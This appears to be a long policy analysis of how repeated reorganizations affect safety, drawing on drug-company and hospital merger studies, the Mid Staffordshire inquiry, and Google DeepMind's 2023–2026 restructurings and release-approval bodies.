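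Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", made to remove a future competitor. In a critique of the study, Economists Incorporated suggests that a buyer that knows the field may instead recognize a hopeless drug sooner. Cunningham and colleagues checked whether buyers were simply keeping the best of several projects, and found the same drop in development when the acquired company had only one. The buyer could still have been better than the seller at recognizing that this one drug would fail. But the drop was concentrated where the buyer had few competitors and a long time left on its own patent, which fits a motive of removing competition better.

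Either way, somebody decided to stop these projects, so they are poor evidence that mergers lose things by accident. They do show that a new owner with different interests can end a line of work that the original owner would have continued.

### What happened to the scientists

Newer studies follow people instead of companies, so they address the question of expertise more directly. The largest is Ornaghi and Cassi's *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (2026), which covers 513 acquisitions between 1988 and 2015 and more than 300,000 inventors named on European patents. The comparison group is inventors with similar records at companies that were not acquired.

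After an acquisition, inventors at the acquired company were 12 to 19 percentage points more likely to move to another employer. They were also 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to stop patenting, with about two patents lost for each inventor who stopped. Inventors who moved produced about 30% fewer patents than their counterparts, and those who stayed produced about 11% fewer.

Ornaghi and Cassi (2026) report in *Do Pharmaceutical Acquisitions Undermine Innovation by Disrupting Human Capital* that drug companies' best inventors are normally 18% less likely than others to stop patenting, but that this advantage largely disappeared in an acquisition. This suggests that companies were not only pruning weaker research. Ornaghi and Cassi call the result "manslaughter acquisitions" because the loss needn't be intended. In one of their examples, Glaxo bought Wellcome and then closed Wellcome's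 main British laboratory, which employed about 1,500 people. Industry observers thought Glaxo lost more talent than it had expected.

Patents are an imperfect record of a career, because someone who stops patenting may have retired, become a manager or stayed in the same laboratory without inventing anything new. Ornaghi and Cassi count people as having stayed only if they file another patent, so the 11% leaves out anyone who stayed but didn't patent again. They also can't always tell whether someone left before or after the deal. A scientist who leaves a failing company just before its sale would appear to have left because of the merger.

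Other studies mostly agree that more inventors leave after an acquisition. In biotechnology, Verginer and Riccaboni (2025) found 13.5% more turnover among inventors after acquisitions and a 35% fall in their patent output. Wang (2024), whose study Ornaghi and Cassi discuss, found a smaller rise in departures across several industries, just under 6 percentage points. Estimates of how many inventors leave vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues found that only 22% of inventors at acquired companies ended up working for the buyer. Ornaghi and Cassi found that 73% of inventors who kept patenting stayed, and they suspect that Cunningham and colleagues tracked an unusual group.

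Together, these studies make it likely that drug companies lose expertise through acquisitions. They support LaMattina's claim about departures better than the company-level studies support his claim about research as a whole, because they have much larger comparison groups and show departures among people a buyer would presumably want to keep.

Of the later patents by inventors who stayed, 57% included a colleague from the buyer. Inventors who worked with the buyer's scientists had only a small, temporary decline in productivity, while the others accounted for most of the loss. But the collaborators had also been more productive before the deal, so buyers may have chosen the strongest people to work with, and mixing the teams may not be what protected them.

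### The case for scale

Patients benefit when a drug reaches the market, and most patents never lead to one. Al-Chanati (2025), in *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation*, therefore counted launches rather than patents, and found more launches after acquisitions. A small company's project was more likely to reach the market if a large company bought it than if another small company did. Large companies have more money and more experience bringing drugs through trials.

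Cornerstone Research, an economic consultancy, published this study on its website, and such firms often advise companies on mergers. A more serious problem is that buyers choose which projects to acquire. Large companies may outbid small ones for the most promising projects, which would do better under any owner. This makes mergers look better, the opposite of the bias from weak pipelines.

The results on launches and patents are compatible. Developing a drug takes about 12 years on average, so a merger could help projects that are already in trials while reducing the number of new compounds that enter them. Executives would see the benefit long before the drop in new compounds led to fewer launches.

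LaMattina's broader claim, that mergers caused the industry's decline, is weaker. PharmaTimes' *Mergers have 'devastating' effect on pharma R&D* (2011) reports that he compared recent output with the 1990s, which people remember as the heyday of new drug approvals. Over a longer period there may be no decline to explain. Munos (2009) examined about 1,200 new drugs that the US regulator had approved since 1950 and found that companies' output had stayed essentially constant. Munos attributed this constant output to limits in how companies do research, which mergers had neither created nor fixed.

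### What carries over to AI developers

These studies measure patents, projects and spending, but not the quality of safety decisions, which can get worse while those measures rise. A toxicologist who stops a dangerous compound early reduces the number of active projects, so a merged company that lost its toxicologist might look more productive for a while. The studies also don't show that merged drug companies sold more dangerous drugs.

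Even if mergers did weaken drug companies' judgement, an outside regulator would still decide whether each drug could go on sale. A company has to persuade the regulator with trial results, so a team that has forgotten why it distrusted a certain test may lose time or have its application refused. This protection is incomplete, because regulators depend on companies to run the trials and report side effects. OpenAI and Google largely approve their own models, so a similar loss of knowledge there could affect the release decision itself, and an outsider would be less likely to catch the mistake before release.

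The loss of people after drug company mergers is more likely to apply to AI research than the specific numbers are. In a submission to Britain's competition authority, Ornaghi (2026) argues that this loss probably extends to other industries, and cites high turnover among staff who join technology companies through acquisitions. He expects the most damage where a few people produce most of the results, where teams are closely connected, and where the merger closes or moves laboratories or changes how much freedom researchers have. A small group of AI safety testers can easily meet the first two conditions.

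However, almost all of this research concerns one company buying another, often to save money. Google already owned both Brain and DeepMind when it merged them, and a developer that combines two of its own divisions can keep every employee and office. The fairest comparison for such a merger is probably with the scientists who kept their jobs, whose output fell by 11%, although they also had to adjust to a new owner.

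## Repeated restructuring and patient safety in health systems

The drug company studies measured patents and projects rather than harm to people. Hospitals record deaths, infections, falls and waiting times, often in the same way across a country, so researchers can check whether patients were worse off after a reorganization. Health systems also reorganize often enough to raise the question of whether several reorganizations close together do more damage than the same number spread out.

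### Four studies of hospital mergers

England's National Health Service (NHS) runs its hospitals through public bodies called trusts. Fulop and colleagues (2002) studied nine London trusts created by mergers in 1998 and 1999. *All Pain and No Gain?* (Protopsaltis, Fulop and colleagues, 2003) gives a fuller account. The team held 96 interviews in four of the trusts, with managers, clinical staff and outsiders such as patient representatives. Interviews are good for learning how a merger disrupts work, but they record impressions. The team compared the merged trusts with unmerged ones only on management costs.

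About half of England's 223 general hospitals merged between 1997 and 2006. *Can governments do it better?* (Gaynor, Laudicella and Propper, 2012) used hospital records to compare merged hospitals with the three most similar unmerged ones outside their local area, from two years before the government approved each merger until four years after. Many of the merged hospitals were short of money, which would normally make it hard to separate the effect of the merger from the effect of financial trouble. But the government was less likely to merge hospitals near closely contested parliamentary seats, so some hospitals were not merged for reasons that had little to do with how well they were run. This gave the study a better comparison group than most studies of company mergers have.

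*Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) used data from Medicare, the US federal insurance program that mainly covers older people, to compare 246 hospitals that changed owners between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that didn't. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) studied hospitals bought by private equity firms, which often load a hospital with debt and resell it within three to seven years. It compared about 662,000 Medicare stays at 51 purchased hospitals with 4.2 million at 259 similar hospitals.

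| Study | Deaths | Adverse events and readmissions | Waiting times | Patient experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protopsaltis and colleagues, London | Not measured | Some interviewees believed that services had neglected clinical standards | Interviewees reported longer waits at the one general hospital trust | Interviewees reported more complaints |
| Gaynor and colleagues, England | No clear change after heart attacks or hip fractures; up 6–8% after strokes in the second and third years | Stroke readmissions up, but the rise began before the merger | Average wait up 10% by the fourth year | Not measured |
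| Beaulieu and colleagues, US | No significant change | No significant change in readmissions | Not measured | Worse, like a fall from the 50th to the 41st percentile |
| Kannan and colleagues, US private equity | No significant change within 30 days | Falls, infections and similar events up 25%; no change in readmissions | Not measured | Not measured |

### Deaths

Most of the results on deaths are null. The estimate by Beaulieu and colleagues is precise enough to be informative, with a 95% confidence interval from 20 fewer deaths per 10,000 admissions to 14 more. The average acquired hospital had about 3,000 Medicare admissions a year, so a change of ownership there probably caused no more than about four extra deaths a year and prevented no more than six, though a few hospitals could have had a much larger increase.

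The stroke result from England is more worrying. Roughly 28% of stroke patients at these hospitals died within 30 days, so an increase of 6–8% means about two more deaths for every 100 patients. Gaynor and colleagues checked whether the merged hospitals had started to admit sicker patients and found no sign of it. However, they tested ten measures of waiting and care in each of the four years after a merger, and about two of those 40 results would look significant by chance alone. Seven did, all of them harmful. The seven are not independent, since they all concern waiting times or stroke care, and a bad second year tends to go with a bad third. The pattern is probably more than chance, but it doesn't show that mergers make hospitals deadlier in general.

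Some mergers may save lives. *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* (Jiang, Fingar and colleagues, 2021) compared 172 merged rural hospitals in the United States with 266 that stayed independent. Deaths from heart attacks, heart failure, strokes and pneumonia fell more at the merged hospitals. A buyer can bring money and specialists that a small hospital lacks. But the study counted deaths in hospital, and a hospital can reduce those by transferring its sickest patients to other hospitals. Kannan and colleagues saw signs of this after private equity purchases. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, transfers rose by 12%, and the improvement had faded by 30 days after discharge.

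### Falls, infections and waiting

The clearest harm in these four studies is the increase in adverse events after private equity firms bought hospitals. The rate rose by 4.6 per 10,000 stays, from about 18 to about 23. Bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins, rose by 38% even though the hospitals inserted 16% fewer lines. Surgical infections doubled, but so few patients had the relevant operations that the increase could be due to chance.

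A study of death rates could easily miss harm on this scale. Assuming one in ten of the extra events were fatal, they would add about half a death per 10,000 stays, when about 340 patients per 10,000 died in hospital anyway. The null results on deaths are therefore weak evidence that care was just as safe. Similarly, a developer or regulator who waits for the worst outcome to become more common may learn very little from seeing no increase.

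Private equity firms also tend to cut staff, which Kannan and colleagues suggest may explain part of the increase. The study is therefore better evidence about cost cutting under a new owner than about reorganization. The effect also varies by setting. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after such firms bought primary care practices, and slightly fewer emergency visits.

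Longer waits in England seem to have come largely from lost capacity. By the fourth year, merged hospitals had about 11% fewer beds and staff than they would otherwise have had. Where a merger left patients with few other hospitals nearby, the hospitals cut planned admissions much less, and long waits rose less. The government often wanted to remove spare capacity, so the longer waits may have resulted from intended cuts rather than from confusion caused by the mergers.

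The decline in patient experience at acquired US hospitals seems due more to worse owners than to temporary disruption. It grew over the three years after the purchase and came mostly from hospitals whose buyers already had poor scores. Harvard Medical School quotes Beaulieu as cautioning that the study estimated averages, so some mergers could still be good for patients.

### Staff turnover and change fatigue

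In the London interviews, staff going through mergers described anxiety, heavier workloads and having to work beside people they had considered rivals, and some looked for other jobs. Senior managers lost control of strategy and daily operations at some point early in each merger, often because middle managers hadn't yet been appointed. Some outlying community services went without proper management for months. However, previously scattered specialist services gained influence, and some staff welcomed the chance to help redesign their work.

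Protopsaltis and colleagues also cite an older American study by Greene of mergers involving 36 hospitals, in which most staff reported more stress and lower morale for several years. This is evidence of strain after a single merger, whereas change fatigue builds up over several changes. Researchers usually measure change fatigue by asking staff how far they agree that, for example, their employer changes too much too often. The answers can also reflect overwork or dislike of a particular manager. To separate these from fatigue, a hospital would need scores from before and after each reorganization.

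Staffing records from England show that the share of hospital spending on temporary agency staff rose by about 1.2 percentage points, or about a third, within four years of a merger. That suggests merged hospitals were replacing some permanent staff with people who didn't know the wards, although some hospitals may have cut too many posts.

Kannan and colleagues point out that other research links adverse events to nurse staffing, so it's plausible that reorganizations drive staff away and that patients then suffer more falls and infections. But the link between change fatigue and patient harm is still mostly an inference, because none of the four studies measured both in the same hospitals. The English mergers also offer some evidence against a strong link. The hospitals used far more agency staff, but deaths after heart attacks and hip fractures didn't clearly rise.

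### How repetition could make things worse

A second reorganization may begin before staff have finished the first. Two years after the London mergers, improvements to services were at least 18 months behind. A year later, the delay had reached as much as two and a half years, according to HSJ (2002), a magazine for health service managers. A hospital that needs 30 months to recover from a reorganization would spend half its time recovering if it reorganized every five years, and would never fully recover if it reorganized every two, even if each reorganization did no more damage than the last. In AI, Meta cut about 600 jobs in Superintelligence Labs four months after creating it.

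Managers may also leave before the results appear. In England, the increase in waiting times became statistically significant only in the third and fourth years, and by the fourth year a merger had worsened a hospital's annual finances by nearly £3 million. A chief executive who left after two years could honestly say the merger had done no harm. The successor would inherit longer waits and a deficit, and might decide the hospital needed another reorganization.

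Staff who expect a new routine to disappear have less reason to learn it. A nurse who spends 20 hours learning a reporting system that saves an hour a week needs 20 weeks to recover that time. If managers replace the system every three months, the nurse would save time by ignoring each new one. Employees at BP's Texas City refinery seem to have reasoned similarly about safety initiatives. This reasoning could do lasting damage, because staff might also ignore a good system that managers intended to keep.

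Repeated mergers could instead make an organization better at handling them, though Protopsaltis and colleagues cite an argument that few organizations merge often enough for this to happen. Staff who saw their hospital lose track of test results in one merger may know to protect them in the next, but they would have to still be there, and turnover makes that less likely.

### Mid Staffordshire

Many patients at Stafford Hospital suffered serious neglect between 2005 and 2009. A public inquiry chaired by the barrister Robert Francis later examined why the organizations overseeing the hospital hadn't stopped the neglect. According to the government page *Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry 2013*, the inquiry covered the bodies that bought the hospital's services, supervised it or regulated it.

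The government was reorganizing many of these bodies at the time. In 2006 it merged local primary care trusts, which bought care for patients, into larger ones, and did the same with the regional authorities above them. In 2008 it replaced the local patient forums with new networks, and in 2009 it replaced the national inspectorate. According to Oxfordshire County Council's summary of the inquiry, the local and regional bodies lost focus on patient care while being reorganized. Agencies often failed to share what they knew, and each assumed that others were carrying out important functions properly.

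Such information is easy to lose in a handover, especially if an official never wrote down their doubts about a hospital's death rate. Francis called the general problem "disruptive loss of corporate memory and focus resulting from repeated, multi-level reorganisation", a phrase the prime minister, David Cameron, read out in Parallel Parliament's *Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust (Inquiry) Debate* (2013).

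One result of this confusion over responsibility was that the hospital gained foundation status, which gave it more independence, shortly before the national inspectorate began a special investigation prompted by the hospital's death rates. According to the Health Foundation's summary, the inquiry found that the outside agencies' responsibilities were poorly defined and that constant reorganization made this worse. Kmietowicz (2013) reports in *Organisations not individual people are to blame, says Francis* that Francis considered it a "futile exercise" to identify the individuals responsible because so many were accountable. Haddon-Cave had found much the same confusion at the Ministry of Defence but still named individuals.

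The reorganizations explain why outsiders took so long to act better than they explain why care was so bad at Stafford, because they affected the whole of England and most hospitals had no comparable failure. Bevan Brittan's *Mid Staffordshire NHS Inquiry Report*, a law firm's summary, accepts that successive reforms may have been mitigating circumstances but concludes that the bodies buying care still failed to take adequate steps. Poor communication and a tolerance of low standards could also have hidden the problems under a stable structure.

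### The abolition of NHS England

Francis thought that the health service could make most of his recommended changes within the structure the government had just created, and Cameron told Parliament he hoped the new structure would be given time to settle. NHS England, a central part of that structure, took over the day-to-day running of the health service in 2013. In March 2025 a later government announced that it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the health department.

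By September 2026, before the reorganization was complete, Britain had a new prime minister and a new health secretary, Yvette Cooper. The bill to abolish NHS England was on its way back to the House of Commons. The Institute for Government's *Will Yvette Cooper and Andy Burnham still abolish NHS England?* (2026) raised the possibility that the new leaders would drop the plan.

The government has since reversed parts of it. In October, Cooper dropped a proposal to close Healthwatch England, which independently represents patients, after members of several parties objected (Patient Safety Learning, *Yvette Cooper drops plans to abolish Healthwatch after outcry*, 2026). The same month, the Department of Health and Social Care updated its patient safety fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), to show that the body that investigates safety failures in the health service would keep its current legal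 status. These reversals may protect patients, but staff at both bodies presumably spent months unsure whether their work would continue, and a proposed reorganization can distract people even if it never happens.

It is too early to know whether the abolition has harmed patients. The Department of Health and Social Care was still revising the description of its future role on 12 November 2026. If the English hospital mergers are a guide, some effects will take three or four years to appear and will be hard to separate from the effects of budgets and staff shortages.

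### Whether repetition matters in itself

Four reorganizations can do more harm than one simply because there are more of them. In the earlier calculation about 20 safety duties, every reorganization is equally risky, so the risk grows only with their number. Repetition would add harm of its own only if a later reorganization did more damage than an earlier one of the same kind, or if two close together did more damage than two far apart.

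None of the four hospital studies tests that. Gaynor and colleagues counted each hospital as merged only once, and the American studies estimated the effect of a purchase without accounting for the hospital's history. A proper test would compare hospitals in similar financial condition that went through one, two or three reorganizations in the same decade. Finding enough of them would be difficult, because hospitals that reorganize repeatedly were often already failing. Some countries would also have few stable hospitals left for comparison. More than 90% of Norway's public hospitals went through at least one merger between 2000 and 2010, according to *The effect of hospital mergers on long-term sickness absence among hospital employees*.

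Researchers therefore haven't shown that repetition has an effect of its own. Francis's finding is the most direct evidence that it does, but it comes from a retrospective investigation of a single failure. The evidence that recovery is slow is better, and that alone is a good reason to leave time between reorganizations. An organization that reorganizes again within two or three years will often not know what effects the last reorganization had.

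## Who approves model releases at Google, 2023 to 2026

Google changed the structure or leadership of its main AI division five times between April 2023 and August 2026, about once every eight months, and planned a sixth change for September. The merged London hospitals fell as much as two and a half years behind on their planned improvements. If an AI division recovers at a similar pace, Google DeepMind has never fully recovered from one change before the next began.

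The changes matter most for safety if they changed who can approve or stop a release, or weakened the evidence and advice behind that decision. Google's own documents show whether some of the changes did this. For others, the only evidence comes from anonymous employees, and Google disputes part of what they say.

### The bodies that review a model

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). This is the clearest public account of who approves releases, but the report doesn't list the forum's members or explain how they decide. Applications that use the models go through separate launch reviews, so a product can fail its own review even if its model was approved.

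The Responsibility and Safety Council checks Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, Google's published ethical commitments. Belias (2024), then the lab's head of product policy, said the council advised research and product teams on their most important work. In April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called it an internal review group co-chaired by the lab's chief operating officer. By December, Google DeepMind (2025) also said it reviewed ethics and safety assessments. The council is therefore one of the groups that make recommendations.

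The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, also makes recommendations. It studies the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. The AGI Futures Council has different members, who come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. It advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI.

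The AGI Futures Council is the only one of these bodies that Google describes as including Alphabet directors, and Google doesn't state any role for it in individual releases. At OpenAI, by contrast, a board committee can delay a release. Google's Launch Review forum can presumably stop a release by withholding approval. Google doesn't say in these documents who could stop a release that the forum wanted to approve, although Sundar Pichai, as chief executive, presumably could.

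Google can also change the outcome of a review by changing the principles that reviewers apply, without reorganizing any of these bodies. Nolan reports that in February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles a commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. A council that judged such a contract against the principles would have applied a different standard in 2024 than in 2026, even with the same members.

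### Section 4 of the framework

Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, was the first to have a section on governance. In that three-sentence section (Section 4), Google DeepMind describes the responsibilities for assessing and reducing risk as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but doesn't specify what they are or who holds them.

The framework does not name the "appropriate governance function" that must accept the remaining risk before a release and that reviews important changes to a safety case afterwards. It is no more specific about the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to the framework itself.

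A member of the research organization GovAI, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new version overall but called its governance section thin. The critic wanted Google to identify who makes each decision, including anyone who can stop a release, and to describe how staff can take disagreements to more senior managers.

The February report names the forum that approves releases, which answers part of this criticism. But an outsider still can't tell from either document who hears the dispute if the testers think a model is too dangerous and the forum's members disagree.

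Vague wording is useful in a company that reorganizes often, because Google can move or rename its reviewers without making its framework out of date. OpenAI lists particular posts in one of its frameworks, so it has to reassign their rights if it abolishes them. But because Google's wording is vague, a reader of its framework wouldn't notice if a reorganization left the "appropriate governance function" with nobody in it.

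The GovAI critic also noticed that version 3.1 refers to "Google", whereas earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". Four months later, Google announced plans to move some of its testers out of Google DeepMind. Under the broader wording, those testers would still belong to the organization making the commitments, though this doesn't show that Google changed the wording for that reason.

### Six changes and what they affected

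| Date | Change | Clearest effect on release decisions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Brain and DeepMind merge | One executive leads both labs | Google's announcement |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams join Google DeepMind; others had recently joined Trust and Safety | Two groups with different managers produce safety evidence | Google's announcement |
| October 2024 | The Gemini app team joins Google DeepMind | One executive leads both the model and its main app | Google's announcement |
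| June 2025 | Koray Kavukcuoglu takes a second post, reporting to Pichai | Gemini's development has a second line to the chief executive | The post is documented; its effect rests on anonymous staff |
| August 2026 | Kavukcuoglu replaces Demis Hassabis | Kavukcuoglu has the final say on major decisions | Google's announcement and a spokesperson |
| September 2026 (planned) | About 90 responsibility staff move to global affairs | Some testers leave the division that builds the models | An internal email that a newspaper saw, and Google's statement |

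None of the three announcements from 2023 and 2024 includes a change in who approves releases. Approval may have stayed where it was, or Google may have changed it and seen no reason to tell all its staff.

### The 2023 merger

Before the merger, Jeff Dean led Google's AI and research work, including Brain, and Hassabis led DeepMind. Afterwards, Hassabis led the combined lab. Two anonymous people told Fortune (2023) that Dean would move out of management.

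This change best fits the argument for consolidation, which Google made mainly in terms of speed. If something went wrong with a model from the combined lab, Pichai could question one executive instead of two. But without knowing who approved Brain's and DeepMind's releases before the merger, an outsider can't tell whether Hassabis gained the power to approve releases or only the duty to manage the people who had it.

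The benefit may also have been short-lived. Hassabis handed responsibility for managing Gemini to deputies soon after getting the model started in 2023, according to two anonymous sources in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters report. If they are right, Hassabis did not closely manage Gemini for most of the next three years, although the merger had made him answerable for it.

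The merger also left the team behind the main consumer product, a chatbot then called Bard, in a division outside the new lab. The people who built the model and the people who offered it to the public therefore continued to have different bosses. The teams were still separate when Google had its first serious failure with Gemini.

### The image generator, February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard, which it renamed Gemini a week later. Three weeks after adding the feature, Google stopped the chatbot from making pictures of people because users had found that it produced historically inaccurate ones, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War.

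Shortly before the launch, Google had broken up Responsible Innovation, one of the teams that might have caught such a mistake. The team reviewed AI projects against Google's AI Principles. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a WIRED report from early 2024, describes the sudden departure of the team's founder, Jen Gennai, from her post and the division of its roughly 30 members. A Google spokesperson confirmed that 90% of the team moved to Trust and Safety, which fights abuse of Google's services. Anonymous staff said that nobody seemed to have lost their job, but some had not heard how the reviews would continue.

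The uncertainty about the reviews makes this the best candidate in Google's recent history for an interrupted review. But the report does not establish that the team was due to review the image feature or that the split stopped or weakened that review, and both would have to be true for the split to have caused the failure.

In February 2024, the day after Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people, Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of the division that ran the app, published an explanation. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He also wrote that the model had become more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. A reviewer who tried a few historical prompts should have found the first fault, but a review before launch might have missed the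 second if it developed later.

Other explanations don't involve the split. OpenAI had offered image generation in ChatGPT since the previous autumn, so Google was under pressure to catch up. The feature also involved both the lab that built the models and the division that ran the app, and each could have assumed the other had tested for this. An advocate of consolidation would see the failure as a reason to combine the two.

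There is stronger evidence that the failure led to reorganization than that reorganization led to the failure. In a memo to staff at the end of February, Pichai called the chatbot's responses unacceptable and promised structural changes and improved launch processes. In April he announced the responsibility teams' moves.

### The moves of April and October 2024

The April changes mainly affected who produces the safety evidence. Responsible AI staff moved from Google Research to the main model-building lab, where they reported up to Hassabis. Other responsibility staff had recently moved to Trust and Safety, where Pichai said Google was investing more in AI testing. Clearer accountability was one of the stated aims, but the announcement didn't specify which group would recommend a release or what would happen if the two disagreed.

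Google was changing its review procedures at the same time. *Responsible AI*, a post accompanying Google's report on 2024, says the company had spent the past year building governance structures for AI product launches. If Google's releases became safer or more dangerous after April 2024, it would be hard to tell whether the new procedures or the new reporting lines were responsible.

The October 2024 change probably affected approval more. Until then, the Gemini app belonged to Knowledge and Information, the division that also ran Search and advertising. The division's managers could in principle have refused a new model from Google DeepMind or asked for more work on it. Pichai moved the app team under Hassabis, partly to "enable fast deployment of our new models in the Gemini app" (Pichai, 2024, *The AI opportunity*). On the same day, Raghavan stopped leading the division and became Google's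 chief technologist.

So the move may have left fewer people outside the lab who could object to a release. It's not clear that the app's managers had ever objected on safety grounds, and the image generator's release suggests they weren't a reliable check. Pichai also expected the move to improve feedback between the app and the models, which could help the lab fix faults that users found. The change of manager doesn't seem to have ended separate reviews for applications, which Google still described in 2026.

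### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A model card is a developer's public description of a model, its limits and its test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the card on 16 April, 22 days later. In the meantime, Google's Tulsee Doshi told the news site TechCrunch that the company had held the card back because the release was experimental, and that it had already tested the model for safety.

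If that is right, Google finished the review before releasing the model and was late only in publishing the documentation. If not, it released the model before finishing the review. An outsider could tell which happened from the dates on the internal test reports, but a late card doesn't provide those dates.

A reorganization is not an obvious cause, because the most recent of the six changes was five months old by then and the next was more than two months away. The October move could have contributed more slowly, by making it easier to put a new model into the app before the paperwork was ready. But competition or a policy of treating experimental releases as exempt could have had the same effect under any structure.

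The current framework would close only part of that gap. In it, Google promises to assess a new frontier model for dangerous abilities before the first external release, and calling a public release experimental wouldn't be enough to qualify it for the low-risk exception. But the framework sets no deadline for publishing a model card. Its disclosure section covers telling governments, and perhaps other organizations, about certain serious risks.

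Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3. When it launched the model in November 2025, it published a report on how it had tested the model against the framework's thresholds and why it had judged the model safe to deploy. The UK AI Security Institute had early access, and outside evaluators such as Apollo Research assessed the model. Google had given Kavukcuoglu a second reporting line in the meantime, so this improvement counts against the idea that each reorganization made Google's reviews worse.

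### Kavukcuoglu's second post, June 2025

In June 2025 Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, to put Gemini into products across the company. Kavukcuoglu reported to Pichai in the new role but remained chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, where Hassabis was still chief executive. He also moved from London to Google's headquarters in California.

The arrangement did not formally take release decisions away from Hassabis. A chief technology officer who reports only to the lab's chief executive would normally have to accept that executive's decision or go over their head. But if Kavukcuoglu had disagreed with Hassabis about whether a model was ready, he could have raised it with Pichai, whom he already had a regular reason to talk to about putting Gemini into products.

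Several accounts suggest that, in practice, power shifted from Hassabis to Kavukcuoglu. Five anonymous sources told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year by August 2026. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said he had increasingly passed his Gemini duties to Kavukcuoglu, and not against his will. The Information reported that Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. Hassabis came close to confirming this in August 2026, when he told staff that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while".

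For about a year, someone other than the chief executive was probably running Gemini. Accident investigators worry about this kind of gap between the organization chart and the actual work, although here the change seems to have been deliberate and the person who took over knew the work well. This doesn't establish who made the final decision at the Launch Review forum.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, holds no executive title, but one of Cai's sources said he had used his implicit power to steer resources towards particular research, such as AI that can improve itself. In April 2026 Brin urged hundreds of Google DeepMind staff to move faster, according to another person's account of the meeting. Google declined to answer questions about his involvement. These actions are not release approvals, but a forum member deciding whether to delay a release would probably know what Brin wanted.

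### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Pichai and Hassabis announced that Kavukcuoglu would lead Google DeepMind as a senior vice president. Hassabis became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and gave up day-to-day management to advise on models and research. The lab no longer had its own chief executive.

A Google spokesperson then told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for Google DeepMind. Releasing a flagship model is surely a major decision, so this is the closest Google has come to naming a person who approves such releases. It is still unclear how much power this leaves the Launch Review forum, since Kavukcuoglu might chair it, hear appeals from it or be able to overrule it.

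The new arrangement is closer to the single ownership that supporters of consolidation want, because one person runs model development, frontier research and the app, and has a public title that reflects this. The weakness of single ownership is that the person with the final say is also responsible for getting the models out. This conflict of interest was not new, since Hassabis had been in much the same position, at least formally, since October 2024.

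The change removed a layer between the lab and Google's chief executive. Pichai could already overrule Hassabis, because Google had owned DeepMind since 2014. But Hassabis was a co-founder and Nobel laureate with his own public standing, and overruling him might have had repercussions. Hassabis can still object as chair, but he no longer runs the operation where a problem would probably come up, so someone would have to tell him about it first.

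Staff and Google disagree about how much changed. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to California and that the lab was losing some of its independence. A spokesperson disputed that power was shifting and said the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told employees at a meeting that daily work would stay the same, according to three people with direct knowledge of it. Employees are in a good position to notice a loss of independence, but most learned of the change only as it became public, so they may have known little about who had approved releases before or who would do so next.

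### The delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro

Gemini 3.5 Pro, a flagship model, was overdue when Google changed the leadership. Google had announced it in May 2026 and promised it for June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. By August the model was about two months late.

The reported reason for the delay was performance. Two anonymous sources told Cai that internal tests showed Gemini still behind its rivals in areas such as coding. The engineers who spoke to Nolan likewise blamed a failure to give coding enough priority, which one of them dated to the summer of 2025. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding and multi-step tasks. Neither the staff nor Google attributed the delay to a safety review.

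The August change came too late to have caused the original delay. The delay could well have prompted the change, since an executive told Albergotti that people at Google felt the new management would help speed up AI development, and falling behind would be an obvious reason to want that. An earlier reorganization could still have contributed to the delay, because Cai's sources also blamed disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders. But they blamed a shortage of computing power and Google's bureaucracy too, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one change.

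The delay shows that Google will miss a public deadline if a model isn't good enough. It is weaker evidence that Google would miss one because a model was too dangerous. A model that trails its rivals at coding would embarrass Google as soon as customers compared them, but a dangerous model might sell well for months.

The overlap created the same kind of risk that the invented developer Calder faced when it reorganized during its safety tests. Any safety review of Gemini 3.5 Pro under way on 5 August would have continued under a new head of the lab. Kavukcuoglu had already been overseeing the model, so he was less likely than an outsider to overlook an unfinished test. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a test was lost or cut short.

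### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

In late August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, based on an internal email and staff messages, that about 90 people would move in September from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the lobbying and policy division. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026) summarizes the Journal's report. Google's statement to the newspaper defended bringing the teams together, which confirmed the substance of the plan. DIGITIMES put the move in early September, but its article and the other accounts appeared before then, so they establish that Google announced the move but not that it completed it on time.

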